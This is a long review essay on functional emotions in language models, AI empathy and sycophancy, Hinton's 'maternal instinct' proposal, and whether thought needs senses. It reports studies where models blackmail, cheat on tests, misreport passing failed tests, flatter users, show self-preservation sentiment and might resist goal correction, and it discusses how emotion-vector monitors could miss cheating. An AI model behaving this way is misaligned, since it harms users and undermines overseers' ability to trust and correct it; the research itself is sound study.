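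Adding "calm", "happy" or "loving" made the model more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to agree with users when it shouldn't, and subtracting them made it harsher. Turning up "calm" would therefore reduce blackmail and cheating but increase sycophancy. In one test, a user said that their paintings predicted the future. The unsteered model politely suggested coincidence and proposed a test with a sealed, dated painting. With "loving" added, it told the user not to fear the gift and to paint sunrises after storms. With "calm" subtracted, it swore and demanded that the user see a psychiatrist immediately.

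### No sign of a lasting mood

The emotion vectors represent whichever emotion matters for the words the model is reading or about to write. A person who gets terrible news, by contrast, is usually still sad when she reads a cheerful sentence a minute later. The model uses the same vectors for the emotions of the user, the assistant and any character in a story.

Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a more lasting emotional state. They trained a detector on conversations in which a speaker had an emotion but hid it or talked about something else. The detector did well on similar conversations, but on ordinary documents it picked out passages with little emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of its training data. They found no evidence of a persistent emotional state but do not rule one out. They note that a language model can use earlier text whenever it produces a new token,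 so it may be able to reconstruct a mood without storing one. Their experiments do not address whether the model feels anything.

They also compared the model before and after post-training. Most of the pattern was there before, which suggests that it came from human text. Post-training made "brooding" and "gloomy" more active and "playful" and "enthusiastic" less so. When a user asked about Anthropic retiring it, the earlier version replied that it had no strong sense of self-preservation. The later version wrote that, if it has anything like continuous experience, there is "something unsettling about obsolescence".

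### Gemma's breakdowns

Post-training had a much more visible effect on Gemma, a family of open models from Google. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (March 2026) gave nine models various tasks, many of them number puzzles with no solution, and kept telling them that their answers were wrong. Another AI model rated the frustration in each response from 0 to 10. An apology for failing repeatedly scored 1 or 2, and a response that turned into capital letters and sad faces scored 9 or 10.

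In conversations with eight attempts, more than 70% of the runs with Gemma's 27-billion-parameter model reached a distress score of 5 or higher. Google's Gemini models also showed raised levels of distress, but for every model from another developer, less than 1% of runs reached that score. Distress built up over repeated attempts, with Gemma's average score rising from 1.5 on the first to 5.5 on the eighth.

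To find out where the difference came from, Soligo and colleagues compared Google's Gemma with Alibaba's Qwen and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo, before and after post-training. Models don't reliably answer questions before post-training, so the researchers gave every model the same opening of a response and scored how it continued. The models were broadly similar before post-training. From a neutral opening, 2% of Gemma's continuations expressed high frustration before post-training and 6% did after it, compared with none from the post-trained Qwen and OLMo. The researchers had no access to the details of Google's training, so they could not identify which part was responsible.

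The researchers then tried to fix the problem. Training Gemma on 650 calm responses did not help, but direct preference optimisation did. This method uses pairs of answers to the same question and makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the other. Training on 280 pairs, each with a calm answer and a frustrated one, cut the share of highly frustrated responses from 35% to 0.3%. The improvement carried over to kinds of question that were not in the training pairs, and Gemma's scores in mathematics and science did not fall. The training was less effective once a breakdown had begun. When the researchers started the model in the middle of one, 38% of its continuations were still highly frustrated.

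Anthropic warns that training a model not to express emotion might teach it to hide the underlying pattern. That would matter because a model can cheat while its desperation pattern is active and its writing stays composed. Soligo and colleagues found signs that Gemma had not learned to hide emotion. Retraining only the last layers would be enough to change the wording, but it did little to reduce expressed emotion. Retraining a few middle layers worked almost as well as retraining all of them. A measure of emotion inside the network also fell. The researchers caution that a more capable model might be better at concealment.

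### The same tests on other models

Other researchers have found similar maps of emotion in several open models. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) tested two small ones and found correlations with human ratings of pleasantness of up to 0.76 and 0.83, close to Claude's 0.81. The results for arousal were less reliable, with a correlation of up to 0.45 using stories written by one of the models but only 0.21 using stories written by the other.

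*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) is a closer replication, using 205,200 new stories and a version of Gemma without any post-training. The correlation for pleasantness was 0.72, which supports the idea that the map comes from human text. But Hollowell found much of the map already present in the fixed list of numbers that represents each token before any context is processed. A tidy arrangement of emotions may therefore show little more than that a model has learned which emotion words are alike. Steering is better evidence, but neither replication included it.

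*Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) found that emotion vectors changed behaviour in models with as few as 124 million parameters. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), three raters who did not know which texts were steered agreed that steering between joy and anger changed the tone as intended. Steering towards anger also reduced the text to garbled profanity. If steering is strong enough to damage a model, a change in its behaviour may reflect the damage rather than the emotion.

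Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad*, ran into this problem when they repeated the cheating test in November 2026. On one impossible programming task, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B cheated in 97% of runs. Subtracting a "desperation" vector reduced this to 64%, while subtracting a random vector made no difference. They also used stories about jobs such as tuning a piano or repairing a leak to build a vector for a task that is going badly. Subtracting it reduced cheating to 39%. The model still identified the contradiction between the tests, but kept trying honest solutions for longer.

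Doubling the dose stopped the cheating altogether, but only because the model no longer detected its failures. In 13 of 20 runs, it repeatedly reported passing a test it had just failed.

Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues split the "going badly" vector into the part that overlapped with 53 emotion vectors and the remainder, then steered with each part at the same strength. Subtracting the emotional part cut cheating to 33%, while subtracting the remainder cut it only to 70%. So the effect in Qwen was largely emotional, although it involved a blend of shame, frustration and several other emotions more than desperation alone.

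The other models tested behaved less consistently. In GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, subtracting the vector reduced cheating, but adding it did not increase cheating. In a newer Gemma model, steering changed the cheating rate on one set of tasks but had no effect on another, where it was unclear whether the instructions forbade the shortcut. The steering doses were also about ten times larger than the natural rise before Qwen cheated, so that rise probably explains only part of the cheating.

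### Emotions or ideas of emotions

After Anthropic published its study, The Decoder reported that critics on social media had accused the company of treating a program like a person. Anthropic replies that "desperate" names a measurable pattern with measurable effects, and that people who refuse to use such words will miss important things. The neuroscientist Nicole Rust largely agrees in *What can AI teach us about ‘emotions’?*, published in The Transmitter. She points out that people say a laptop has memory without thinking that it reminisces. She would still prefer a word other than "emotion", but admits that a better one is hard to find.

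The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026) argue in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* that the study found concepts of emotions, not functional emotions. An emotion, they say, reorganises how a mind works. Fear narrows attention, speeds up decisions, prepares for action and lasts until the danger has passed. A language model runs the same fixed sequence of calculations for every token, and in their view the "afraid" vector affects the output just as any other piece of context would. They do not base this objection on Claude's lack of a heartbeat or feelings. They add that a single consistent pattern for fear is more typical of a concept, since the brain activity that accompanies fear varies from one occasion to the next.

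Later results from Qwen partly address this. The "going badly" pattern rose over the ten steps before the model cheated, then fell almost to its level in runs on a solvable task. Steering the model with this pattern changed how soon it gave up on honest work. This is closer to an episode-long shift in motivation than anything available to Goldenberg and Gross in June. Nobody has yet shown that such a pattern narrows a model's attention or speeds up its decisions.

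Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, asks whether these patterns work like pleasant and unpleasant states. The patterns meet the easier conditions, since they vary in degree and arise without anyone asking the model about its feelings. But a belief about someone's emotion could meet those conditions too, just as an actor can keep track of his character's pain without being in pain. Pleasant states should also make a system seek more of whatever caused them, and unpleasant states should make it seek less. Williams finds little evidence of this in Claude. The researchers steered with individual emotions, never along the main axis from unpleasant to pleasant, and "happy" and "sad" had the same effect on blackmail.

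Sofroniew and colleagues accept much of the comparison with acting but argue that the patterns still matter. An actor who plays a blackmailer doesn't threaten anyone in the audience, but a language model does its actual work by playing the assistant. If it portrays the assistant as desperate and has access to an email account, it can send someone a real blackmail threat.

### Machines that nobody meant to make emotional

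Hawkins expects machines to lack human-like emotions unless people add them. Nothing in these studies contradicts him about feelings or bodily changes. Language models are a counterexample for functional emotions, because their developers trained them to predict text and they also learned patterns of desperation and calm. Hawkins could reply that people did add these patterns, since humans with old brains wrote the text, and that a machine trained only on chess would have none. That seems right, but it makes his view less reassuring, because developers can add emotional patterns without intending to or knowing which ones they have added.

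Gemma offers some support for the other half of his view, that thinking does not depend on such emotions. Removing most of its distress did not lower its mathematics scores, as it should have if the distress had been essential to solving problems. Suppressing Qwen's response to failure was a more drastic change, and it did harm because the model lost track of its own mistakes. A machine therefore needs to detect its failures, though it may not need to be upset by them.

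The coffee robot showed that a machine can disobey its owner without any emotion, and these experiments don't contradict that. They do count against the stronger claim that emotion has nothing to do with danger, since steering the model toward "desperate" more than tripled the rate of blackmail. But the model also blackmailed Kyle in 22% of runs without steering, and it did so more often and more calmly when its nervousness was turned down. Monitoring only for signs of agitation would therefore miss some of the worst cases.

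Anthropic suggests monitoring the vectors, so that a surge of desperation triggers extra checks. The results of Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues indicate that this would be hard. In Qwen, 73% of honest runs at some point reached the level at which other runs cheated. A monitor would do better to look for a rise within a single run, which came before 85% of the cheating. Looking for a rise would not have worked in GPT-OSS either, because the level was already high, and equally so in runs that ended in cheating and runs that failed honestly.

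## Whether empathy makes machines more useful or safer

Many developers train their models to sound warm and understanding, hoping this will make the models better at jobs that involve people. Some researchers also hope that a machine with real concern for people would not harm them. Both groups use the word "empathy", which covers several different abilities.

### Four abilities

Suppose a man in hospital says he is fine while gripping the rail of his bed. His nurse recognises that he is frightened. She predicts that a joke will make things worse and that explaining the operation will calm him. She expresses sympathy in her words and tone. She also cares about him, meaning that she wants him to be all right for his own sake.

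These abilities do not always occur together. A con man may recognise that a widow is lonely, predict what she would like to hear and say it warmly, while caring only about her savings. A gruff surgeon may care a great deal about his patients without showing it.

Psychologists divide empathy in a similar way. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) distinguish sharing someone's experience, working out what they think or feel, and being concerned for them, which includes being motivated to reduce their suffering. They hold that AI has no emotional experience, so it can neither share anyone's experience nor be genuinely motivated to help. A machine that feels nothing can't share a feeling, but it could still be motivated to help, since motivation doesn't require feeling.

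The emotional abilities a machine needs depend on its job. A tutor has to recognise that a student who says "I get it" in a flat voice is lost, and predict whether another hint would help or embarrass her. Encouragement is useful too, but praising wrong answers doesn't help her learn. In customer service, recognising anger and staying polite can keep a conversation from getting worse. But a traveller whose suitcase is lost mostly wants it back, and a fair refund policy may do more for her than an agent who cares.

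People go to a companion largely for expressions of sympathy. A lack of caring would also be hardest to notice in a companion, because nobody checks whether its advice left someone better off, whereas a tutor's students sit exams. A company that earns money for every month a user stays may even profit from that user's loneliness. Nursing draws on all four abilities, and caring matters especially because nurses often work unobserved with patients who cannot complain. A machine could still do some nursing tasks, such as checking a drip, without any of these abilities.

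### Tests of emotional intelligence

Language models do very well on written tests of the first two abilities, recognition and prediction. In late 2024 and early 2025, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro gave five such tests to six models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, for *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (2025). Each model took each test ten times. The models averaged 81%, against 56% for the people, many of them university students, who took the tests in the original validation studies.

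In one question, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the test-taker chooses whether Alfonso is most likely to feel joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. In others, the test-taker chooses what someone should do. In one of these, a colleague who has just lost his job starts crying ten minutes before your meeting, and you can listen for a while, cancel the meeting, or promise to talk another day. The models scored 78% on the test with the Alfonso question, where people had scored 60%. Their lowest score was 75%, on the test with the crying colleague.

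Some of the questions are available online, so the models may have seen them in training. A second part of the research makes memory less likely to explain all of the results. ChatGPT-4 wrote new versions of the five tests, and 467 people took both the new and the original versions. The two sets were equally difficult, and other participants judged only 12% of the new scenarios highly similar to an original.

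These tests are still easier than work on a hospital ward in one respect, because the descriptions supply the clues. In one, a concertgoer's heart beats faster and she wishes the moment would last forever, whereas the frightened man's nurse has to notice his grip on the rail herself. The answer key also comes from experts or psychological theory, so a high score shows that a model agrees with them about what would help, which is weaker evidence of usefulness than helping someone.

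### How people rate a machine's sympathy

Researchers study the expression of empathy by asking people to rate sympathetic replies. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) reports four experiments with 556 participants. Each participant read descriptions of good and bad experiences, each with one reply from a person and one from ChatGPT. In the third experiment, the human replies came from volunteers at a Toronto crisis line. ChatGPT's replies averaged 4.08 on a five-point scale for compassion, and the volunteers' averaged 3.47.

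About half of the participants in that experiment knew which reply came from a machine. The machine's lead was 0.83 points among those who did not know and 0.38 among those who did. Participants judged its reply better 74% of the time without labels and 62% with them. But crisis-line volunteers train for telephone calls, where they can listen and ask questions, and a single written reply doesn't test those skills. The raters were also onlookers who did not need comfort themselves.

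Other researchers have separated the effect of an answer's words from the effect of who readers think wrote it. In *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, participants read answers to medical questions from an online forum, and were sometimes told the wrong source. They rated chatbot answers 3.25 for empathy and physicians' answers 2.60, but rated both kinds higher when they believed a physician had written them. They gave the highest ratings to chatbot answers attributed to physicians. Rubin, Li and colleagues, in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, found the same effect of perceived authorship in nine studies with 6,282 participants. Some of their participants would rather wait days or weeks for a person's reply than get a chatbot's at once, according to Workplace Insight's *People put a value on human connection*.

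In four studies by Wenger and colleagues, participants choosing between human and AI replies, and knowing the source of each, chose a human one between 57% and 62% of the time. Yet they rated the AI replies higher. The difference was 0.89 points on a seven-point scale in the first study, where research assistants had written the human replies. It fell to about 0.2 when the human replies came from trained crisis responders or were ones that earlier raters had found highly empathetic. It was about 0.26 in the last study, where participants described situations from their own lives. They also thought that the AI replies had taken more effort.

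Each participant rated only replies from the source she had just chosen, so these ratings don't come from a random comparison. The human replies also came from strangers, and a friend might do better. Still, the results fit the view that people want something besides well-chosen words, perhaps to know that someone spent time on them. Wenger and colleagues acknowledge that the results could also reflect a tendency to avoid advice from machines on most subjects.

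People can also like a reply that does them no good. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), a review of research on how chatbots write, describes experiments by Cheng and colleagues in which people preferred replies that validated them. Those replies changed how people judged responsibility and whether they intended to repair the damage.

### Warmer models and their errors

Training a model to express more warmth can make it less accurate. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested this on five models, from one with 8 billion parameters to OpenAI's GPT-4o. They took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite each reply in a warmer style without changing its content. They trained the models on the rewritten replies and tested them on questions with clear answers, covering general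 knowledge, common myths, conspiracy theories and medicine.

The original models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the error rate by 7.4 percentage points on average, and the increase depended on what else the user wrote.

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors after warmth training (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
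| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and admiration for the model | 5.2 |
| The question and a wrong answer the user believed | 11.0 |
| The question, a wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

For example, when a user who felt down said she thought the Earth was flat, a warm model said how sorry it was and agreed with her. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), a summary by the same researchers, reports that a warm model might call coughing "an interesting response" when asked about the myth that coughing can stop a heart attack.

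To check whether any extra training would have had this effect, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations, with the replies rewritten in a cold, concise style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test.

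Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute the conclusion. They trained three small models on 15,870 conversations from the same source. One version of the training data kept ChatGPT's original replies, which were neither warm nor cold. On the test of common myths, this neutral training lowered the three models' scores by 9, 9 and 3 points, while warm training lowered them by 9, 6 and 2. Shi and colleagues attribute the declines to the mismatch between long, chatty conversations and short factual questions. When they instead used 4,803 examples that resembled the test questions, warm training did little harm on most tests.

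Their results still suggest that warmth may do some harm. One test measures whether a model stays honest when a prompt pressures it to say something it otherwise treats as false. With the better-matched examples, warm training reduced honesty in all three models, from 50% to 27%, from 31% to 22% and from 68% to 55%. All three did better when the training matched the tone to the task, for example with firm replies to false beliefs and warm ones to distress. This second experiment had no neutral version, so it can't show how much of the drop in honesty came from warmth.

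Both teams may be right about the models they tested. Shi and colleagues used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the model of that size in the Oxford study was also the only one to lose general knowledge. Almost any retraining may make small models worse. The larger models in the cold-style comparison stayed accurate when trained to be cold but became less accurate when trained to be warm. Ibrahim and colleagues do not claim that every way of making a model warm would reduce its accuracy, and they suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as a skilled therapist's replies.

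This is consistent with the result in Claude, where strengthening the "loving" pattern made the model agree with users when it shouldn't. Neither result shows that caring makes a machine inaccurate. The Oxford training taught models to sound caring, but someone who cared about a person with chest pains would tell her that coughing won't help and that she should call an ambulance.

Recognising an emotion can also make a model less useful, because it may respond to the emotion instead of doing its task. When Shi and colleagues added sad, angry, happy or desperate remarks to medical questions, the accuracy of one untrained model fell from 43% to 29%. It sometimes referred the user to crisis support instead of answering.

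### Mothers and babies

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, thinks that caring could keep people safe from machines cleverer than they are. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he proposed that developers give advanced AI something like maternal instincts. Rogelberg (2025) covered the proposal for Fortune in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*. Hinton expects any smart AI agent to acquire two instrumental goals, staying alive and getting more control, and he doubts that people could keep such an agent submissive. He bases his alternative on the only case he knows of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one, which Harrison Dupré quotes in *The “Godfather of AI” Has a Bizarre Plan to Save Humanity* as "a mother being controlled by her baby".

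A machine might be able to rewrite its own code, so Hinton also needs to explain why it would keep the instinct. In Tenerife in October 2026, according to ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026), he compared the machine to a mother whose baby cries at night. She may wish she could sleep, but she would not want to lose the instinct that gets her up, because she knows the baby would suffer. This is Bostrom's argument that an agent will protect its final goal, applied to a goal that people would like it to have. The argument applies equally to a goal that is slightly wrong, so a machine that cared about people's safety but not their freedom would have the same reason to resist correction.

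The comparison with a baby also makes the human position look stronger than it would be. A baby can get its mother out of bed, but it can't stop her from moving to another city. The baby is protected because she cares about the right things, and its crying would not help much if she didn't.

Harrison Dupré objects that the science behind the maternal instinct is doubtful. Many women feel no immediate bond with a newborn, and attachment often develops over time. This counts against there being a single ready-made instinct for engineers to copy. The objection has less force against Hinton's broader proposal, which requires only that strong and lasting concern for someone weaker be possible. Many parents have that concern, whether it was instinctive or developed later.

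A more serious difficulty is that nobody knows how to build maternal concern into a machine. BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI* reports that Hinton calls his proposal "the best I can do here, so far". IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026) points out that researchers have no reliable method for making a superintelligent system put human safety first. If developers rewarded a machine for sounding maternal, they might get the expression without the concern, and testing might not reveal the difference. In Tenerife, Hinton compared machines that behave well only when they detect a test to the Volkswagen cars that cheated on emissions tests.

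### Choosing which instincts to copy

Byrnes, who criticised Hawkins's account of where a machine's motives would come from, takes seriously the related idea of trying to give machines social instincts similar to those of humans. Researchers would hope that the machines then reached similar moral intuitions, even about strange situations that nobody had prepared them for. They could also improve on the human version by, for example, turning off jealousy and turning up sympathy and caution. Byrnes thinks this may be the only route to safe AI that doesn't depend on seeing what a machine is thinking.

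He says the obstacle is that nobody can yet write the code for human social instincts, and that code may be very complicated. An instinct could have helped our ancestors in 500 common situations and hurt them in 499 others. Evolution would have kept it because it helped on balance, even if there might be no simple description of what it calculates.

Social instincts also have to connect a feeling to something abstract. People want to be popular, but Byrnes thinks the part of the brain that produces this desire is too simple to represent what popularity is. He thinks the connection may begin with crude signals, such as a smile or a glare, to which the learning part of the brain gradually attaches more complicated ideas. A baby's cry is a signal of this kind. An engineer could easily write a program that detects crying and gives it a low score, but a machine built only to raise that score could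 do so by sedating the baby. The hard part is making the machine pursue the baby's welfare instead of the score, which is the problem of specifying motives again.

Even a perfect copy of human empathy might not be what people want, because people feel empathy more readily for those they love than for strangers. A devoted mother may lie to get her own child into a good school, and a machine with that devotion to its owner could be dangerous to everyone else. Hinton wants machines to care about humanity as a whole, which differs from ordinary maternal care. He also remarked in Tenerife that people consider themselves cleverer than chickens and therefore give chickens no rights. Humans have the full set of social instincts, so his example is a reason not to rely on those instincts to protect a less intelligent species.

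A machine does not have to share these limits. It doesn't get tired of listening, as nurses and crisis-line volunteers do, and its designers could try to make it care about strangers as much as about its owner. They could also leave out spite, which leads people to accept a loss to hurt someone. A machine without spite or jealousy would have fewer reasons to do harm than one with every human emotion. That alone would not make it safe, since the coffee robot has neither and still ignores its owner.

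Hawkins would leave out human-like emotions, Hinton would add a lasting concern for people, and Byrnes would consider copying human social instincts and then adjusting them. None of them proposes giving a machine the full set of human emotions. They disagree about which to include, if any, and the answer depends partly on whether engineers can change one emotion without disturbing the others. Experience with language models suggests this may be hard. For example, turning down nervousness in Claude, which might seem an obvious thing for a designer to remove, made blackmail more common.

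## Whether thinking requires senses

Some researchers deny that language models think at all, for a reason that has nothing to do with emotion. A model that learned only from text has never seen, heard or touched anything. The philosopher David Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, sets out one version of their argument:

1. Language models lack senses.
2. Genuine thought requires senses.
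3. Therefore, language models lack genuine thought.

Chalmers rejects the argument, mainly because he does not believe thought requires senses. Philosophers have long disagreed about this. Aristotle wrote that the soul never thinks without an image, and Hume traced every simple idea to a simple impression. Plato and Descartes thought the mind could work without the senses. The modern debate is about how symbols get their meaning.

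### Harnad's dictionary

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, asks readers to imagine learning Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each definition leads only to more Chinese words, without showing what any of them stands for. Harnad thinks this would be difficult for an adult who already speaks English. People who decipher ancient scripts manage something similar because they already know a language and have some idea of what an ancient people would write about. For someone learning a first language, he thinks it would be impossible, even with all of Chinese literature to read as well. He argues that a computer that only manipulates symbols faces this impossible task.

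Harnad was building on the philosopher John Searle's "Chinese room". Searle imagined himself answering questions in Chinese, a language he didn't know, by following rules for matching the shapes of the symbols. A Chinese speaker would accept his replies, but he would understand neither the questions nor the replies. He concluded that a computer following such rules would not understand them either. As Harnad puts it, the replies would have meaning only for people who read Chinese, just as the words in a book have meaning only for its readers.

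Harnad's solution allows a person to think about things she has never sensed. Suppose a child learns from experience to recognise horses and stripes, and someone tells her that a zebra is a horse with stripes. She can then recognise the first zebra she sees, because the new word is grounded in the two she already knew. In this way, a basic stock of words connected to the senses could support the rest of a language.

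The argument was aimed at programs that follow explicit rules for combining symbols. Harnad thought neural networks could be part of the solution, because they could learn which features of an image distinguish a horse from a donkey. A language model is a neural network, but if its only input is text, it can connect words only to other words. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) discusses this newer form of the difficulty as the "vector grounding problem".

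In a note that critics of language models seldom mention, Harnad wrote that grounding is, strictly speaking, a problem for people who want to explain minds, not for AI in general. If ungrounded symbols produced all the performance that engineers wanted, the engineers would have no reason to demand more. He suspected that grounding would improve performance, especially in robots, but his argument doesn't show that an ungrounded machine must be incapable.

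### Bender and Koller's octopus

In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller used a story to apply the problem to language models. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at finding patterns and eventually learns to predict how B will reply to A. It then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

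The octopus handles small talk well. Then A invents a catapult for coconuts, sends the instructions and asks what B thinks. The octopus doesn't know what a coconut is, but it can reply that the catapult is a cool idea, since B has said such things before. Finally, an angry bear attacks A, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus can't help, because it doesn't know what bears or sticks are and has no similar conversation to copy.

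Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate with it, which usually concerns something outside language. The octopus in their thought experiment receives only the expressions. According to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), they conclude that a system trained on text alone cannot learn meaning, however large it becomes. The textbook describes researchers as still deeply divided on the question.

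Bender and Koller also predicted that a sufficiently sensitive test would expose such a system. This prediction has held up poorly, since chatbots now give passable advice about using sticks against a bear. The comparison is not quite fair, because the octopus overheard only two people, whereas a language model is trained on accounts by many people who have met bears. Bender and Koller could reply that the model is still copying and would fail in a stranger emergency. But if every failure counts as a lack of understanding and every success as copying, no test of performance can settle whether the model understands.

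### Chalmers's pure thinker

Chalmers opposes what he calls the sense-thought thesis: "Thinking requires having had the capacity to sense." It holds that, necessarily, anyone who thinks at a given time was able to sense then or earlier. This allows for someone who loses all their senses and goes on thinking. Because the thesis is meant as a necessary truth, it covers every possible thinker, including machines. Aristotle and Aquinas would have rejected it in this form, since they thought angels could think without senses.

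Sensing normally brings in information from outside, involves a sensory experience, and represents things in an analog way, more like a picture than a string of symbols. But any of these three features can be missing. Someone who pictures her kitchen with her eyes shut receives no input, and someone who sees a snake too briefly to notice it has no experience of it. Chalmers counts anything with even one of the features as sensing, including the body's sense of its own position and condition. This makes his task harder, because his counterexample to the claim that thinking requires senses must have none of them.

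A thought experiment by the eleventh-century Persian philosopher Ibn Sina, known in Europe as Avicenna, comes close to describing a thinker without senses. He imagined a man who comes into existence fully grown, floating in still air with his eyes covered and his limbs apart. Ibn Sina was sure the man would affirm that he existed, though not that he had arms or legs. If Ibn Sina was right, the man is thinking without sensing. But the man could see if someone uncovered his eyes, so he still has the capacity that the thesis requires. He may also be able to feel how his limbs are placed.

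Chalmers imagines a "pure thinker", a being that can think but has never been able to sense and has no mental imagery. It might be an AI system with no inputs or outputs. Suppose it thinks only about arithmetic, judging that one plus one is two and going on to prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers. It could use Euclid's proof, in which no step depends on what anything looks or feels like. The proof takes any finite list of primes, multiplies them together and adds 1. Dividing the result by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of 1, so all its prime factors must be missing from the list. For example, 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13 give 30,031, which is 59 × 509.

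Chalmers knows of no human being who has lacked every sense since birth, and thinks such a person would very probably never learn to think. (Helen Keller, who sometimes comes up in this debate, could touch, taste and smell.) He argues only that a pure thinker, a being that thinks without ever having had senses, is possible. Such a being seems conceivable, and he holds that what seems conceivable is possible unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise.

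One such reason would be a discovery about what thinking is. Chemists discovered that water is H₂O, so a clear, drinkable liquid made of something else isn't water. If scientists discovered that all thinking consists of a process that needs senses, a machine without that process would be doing something else, which Chalmers calls "schminking". He considers five theories that might lead to this conclusion.

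- **Concept empiricism.** On this theory, concepts consist partly of sensory experience or sensory representations. Chalmers finds this plausible for "red" but not for "two". He reads the evidence as showing that people use both sensory and non-sensory representations, and mainly non-sensory ones in mathematics. Even Lawrence Barsalou, a leading concept empiricist, allows that an AI system might have non-sensory concepts.
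- **Externalism.** What a thought is about depends partly on the thinker's surroundings. A person's thoughts about water, for example, are about whichever liquid fills the lakes where she lives. It is much harder to see why thoughts about "plus" would have to depend on anything nearby.
- **The extended mind.** Thinking can include the use of tools, such as a notebook that does the work of memory. Chalmers helped to develop this theory, and he points out that the argument for it compares processes outside the head with processes inside it, so it assumes that some thinking happens without tools.
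- **Embodied and enactive theories.** These are two theories, on which thinking consists partly of processes in the body or of movement. Chalmers accepts that arithmetic may require mental actions, but doubts that it requires an ability to move.

Each theory has a modest version that applies to some thoughts and a strong version that applies to all of them. Chalmers thinks the evidence favours the modest versions, but only a strong version would rule out a pure thinker. He calls his arguments far from conclusive and accepts that someone might discover a hidden essence of thought.

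Chalmers supposes that the arithmetic machine is thinking, then asks whether its lack of senses creates a problem. Searle and Harnad might object to the supposition itself, since a pocket calculator also gets from "1 + 1" to "2". Chalmers doesn't answer this objection. He claims only that if the machine isn't thinking, its lack of senses is not the reason. Arithmetic also suits his case unusually well, because a number may be nothing more than its place among other numbers. A tiger is more than its relations to other animals, so a being that knew only those relations would be missing something about tigers.

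### Red, bicycles and Barack Obama

Chalmers largely agrees about the tiger. He thinks a pure thinker could consider whether it exists, whether something causes its thoughts, and whether the world contains quantities that obey certain laws. But it could not fully grasp "red", "painful" or "loud". He compares it to Mary, a scientist in a well-known thought experiment who knows every physical fact about colour but has spent her life in a black and white room. She can talk sensibly about red without knowing what it looks like. A pure thinker could likewise understand the mechanics of a bicycle without knowing how to ride one. It could have a mathematical concept of space, though arguably not the concept people get from looking around. Experiments are needed to find out how much these gaps affect a real model's answers.

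Arguably, a pure thinker could not think about Barack Obama either, because nothing connects it to him. It could at most think about "the person with such-and-such characteristics". But when a system reads that Obama comes from Hawaii, it receives words that people wrote partly because of Obama himself, and Chalmers thinks this causal chain is enough for the system to refer to him. People rely on the same kind of chain when they talk about Julius Caesar.

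This also gives Chalmers a reply to the story of the octopus. If the octopus can think at all, its word "coconut" refers to coconuts, because real coconuts led A and B to use the word. The octopus understands very little about coconuts, but its word can still refer to them. Chalmers leaves open the separate question of whether the octopus intends to communicate anything.

### Whether text counts as a sense

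Whether a text-only model lacks senses depends on what counts as a sense. Chalmers's broad definition counts any input from outside, including text. If sensing requires sensory experience, language models probably don't qualify, but then it is less clear why thought should require it. Nobody has explained why a machine would need to experience colours or sounds to add two numbers. If sensing requires analog representation, a robot with a digital camera may not qualify either. Critics of language models need a definition that excludes text but still makes it plausible that thought needs senses. Perhaps the best candidate is contact with the world that doesn't depend on anyone's description of it.

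Many current models take images as well as text, so they may have such contact. Chalmers is puzzled because the two kinds of input can differ so little inside the machine. A computer usually stores a red dot as the three numbers 255, 0 and 0. Someone could type out the numbers for every dot in a photograph and give them to a text-only model, and a powerful enough model might handle them about as well as an image model handles the photograph. It is then unclear why only the image model should have the concept of red. Chalmers sees three possible answers: neither model can have sensory concepts, both can, or only the image model can because images play a different role in how it works. He leans tentatively towards the view that both can.

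In *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) defend almost the opposite view. They argue that people connected words to the world by seeing snow, feeling how cold it is and answering to one another for what they say about it. Language models exploit the patterns in what people wrote, which gets around the grounding problem without solving it. In their example, a model learns that people say Paris is the capital of France, not that it is. Pictures don't help, because a photograph is another representation that people made, and a model that links the word "Paris" to pixels has only connected two sets of representations. They apply the same reasoning to a robot's sensor data.

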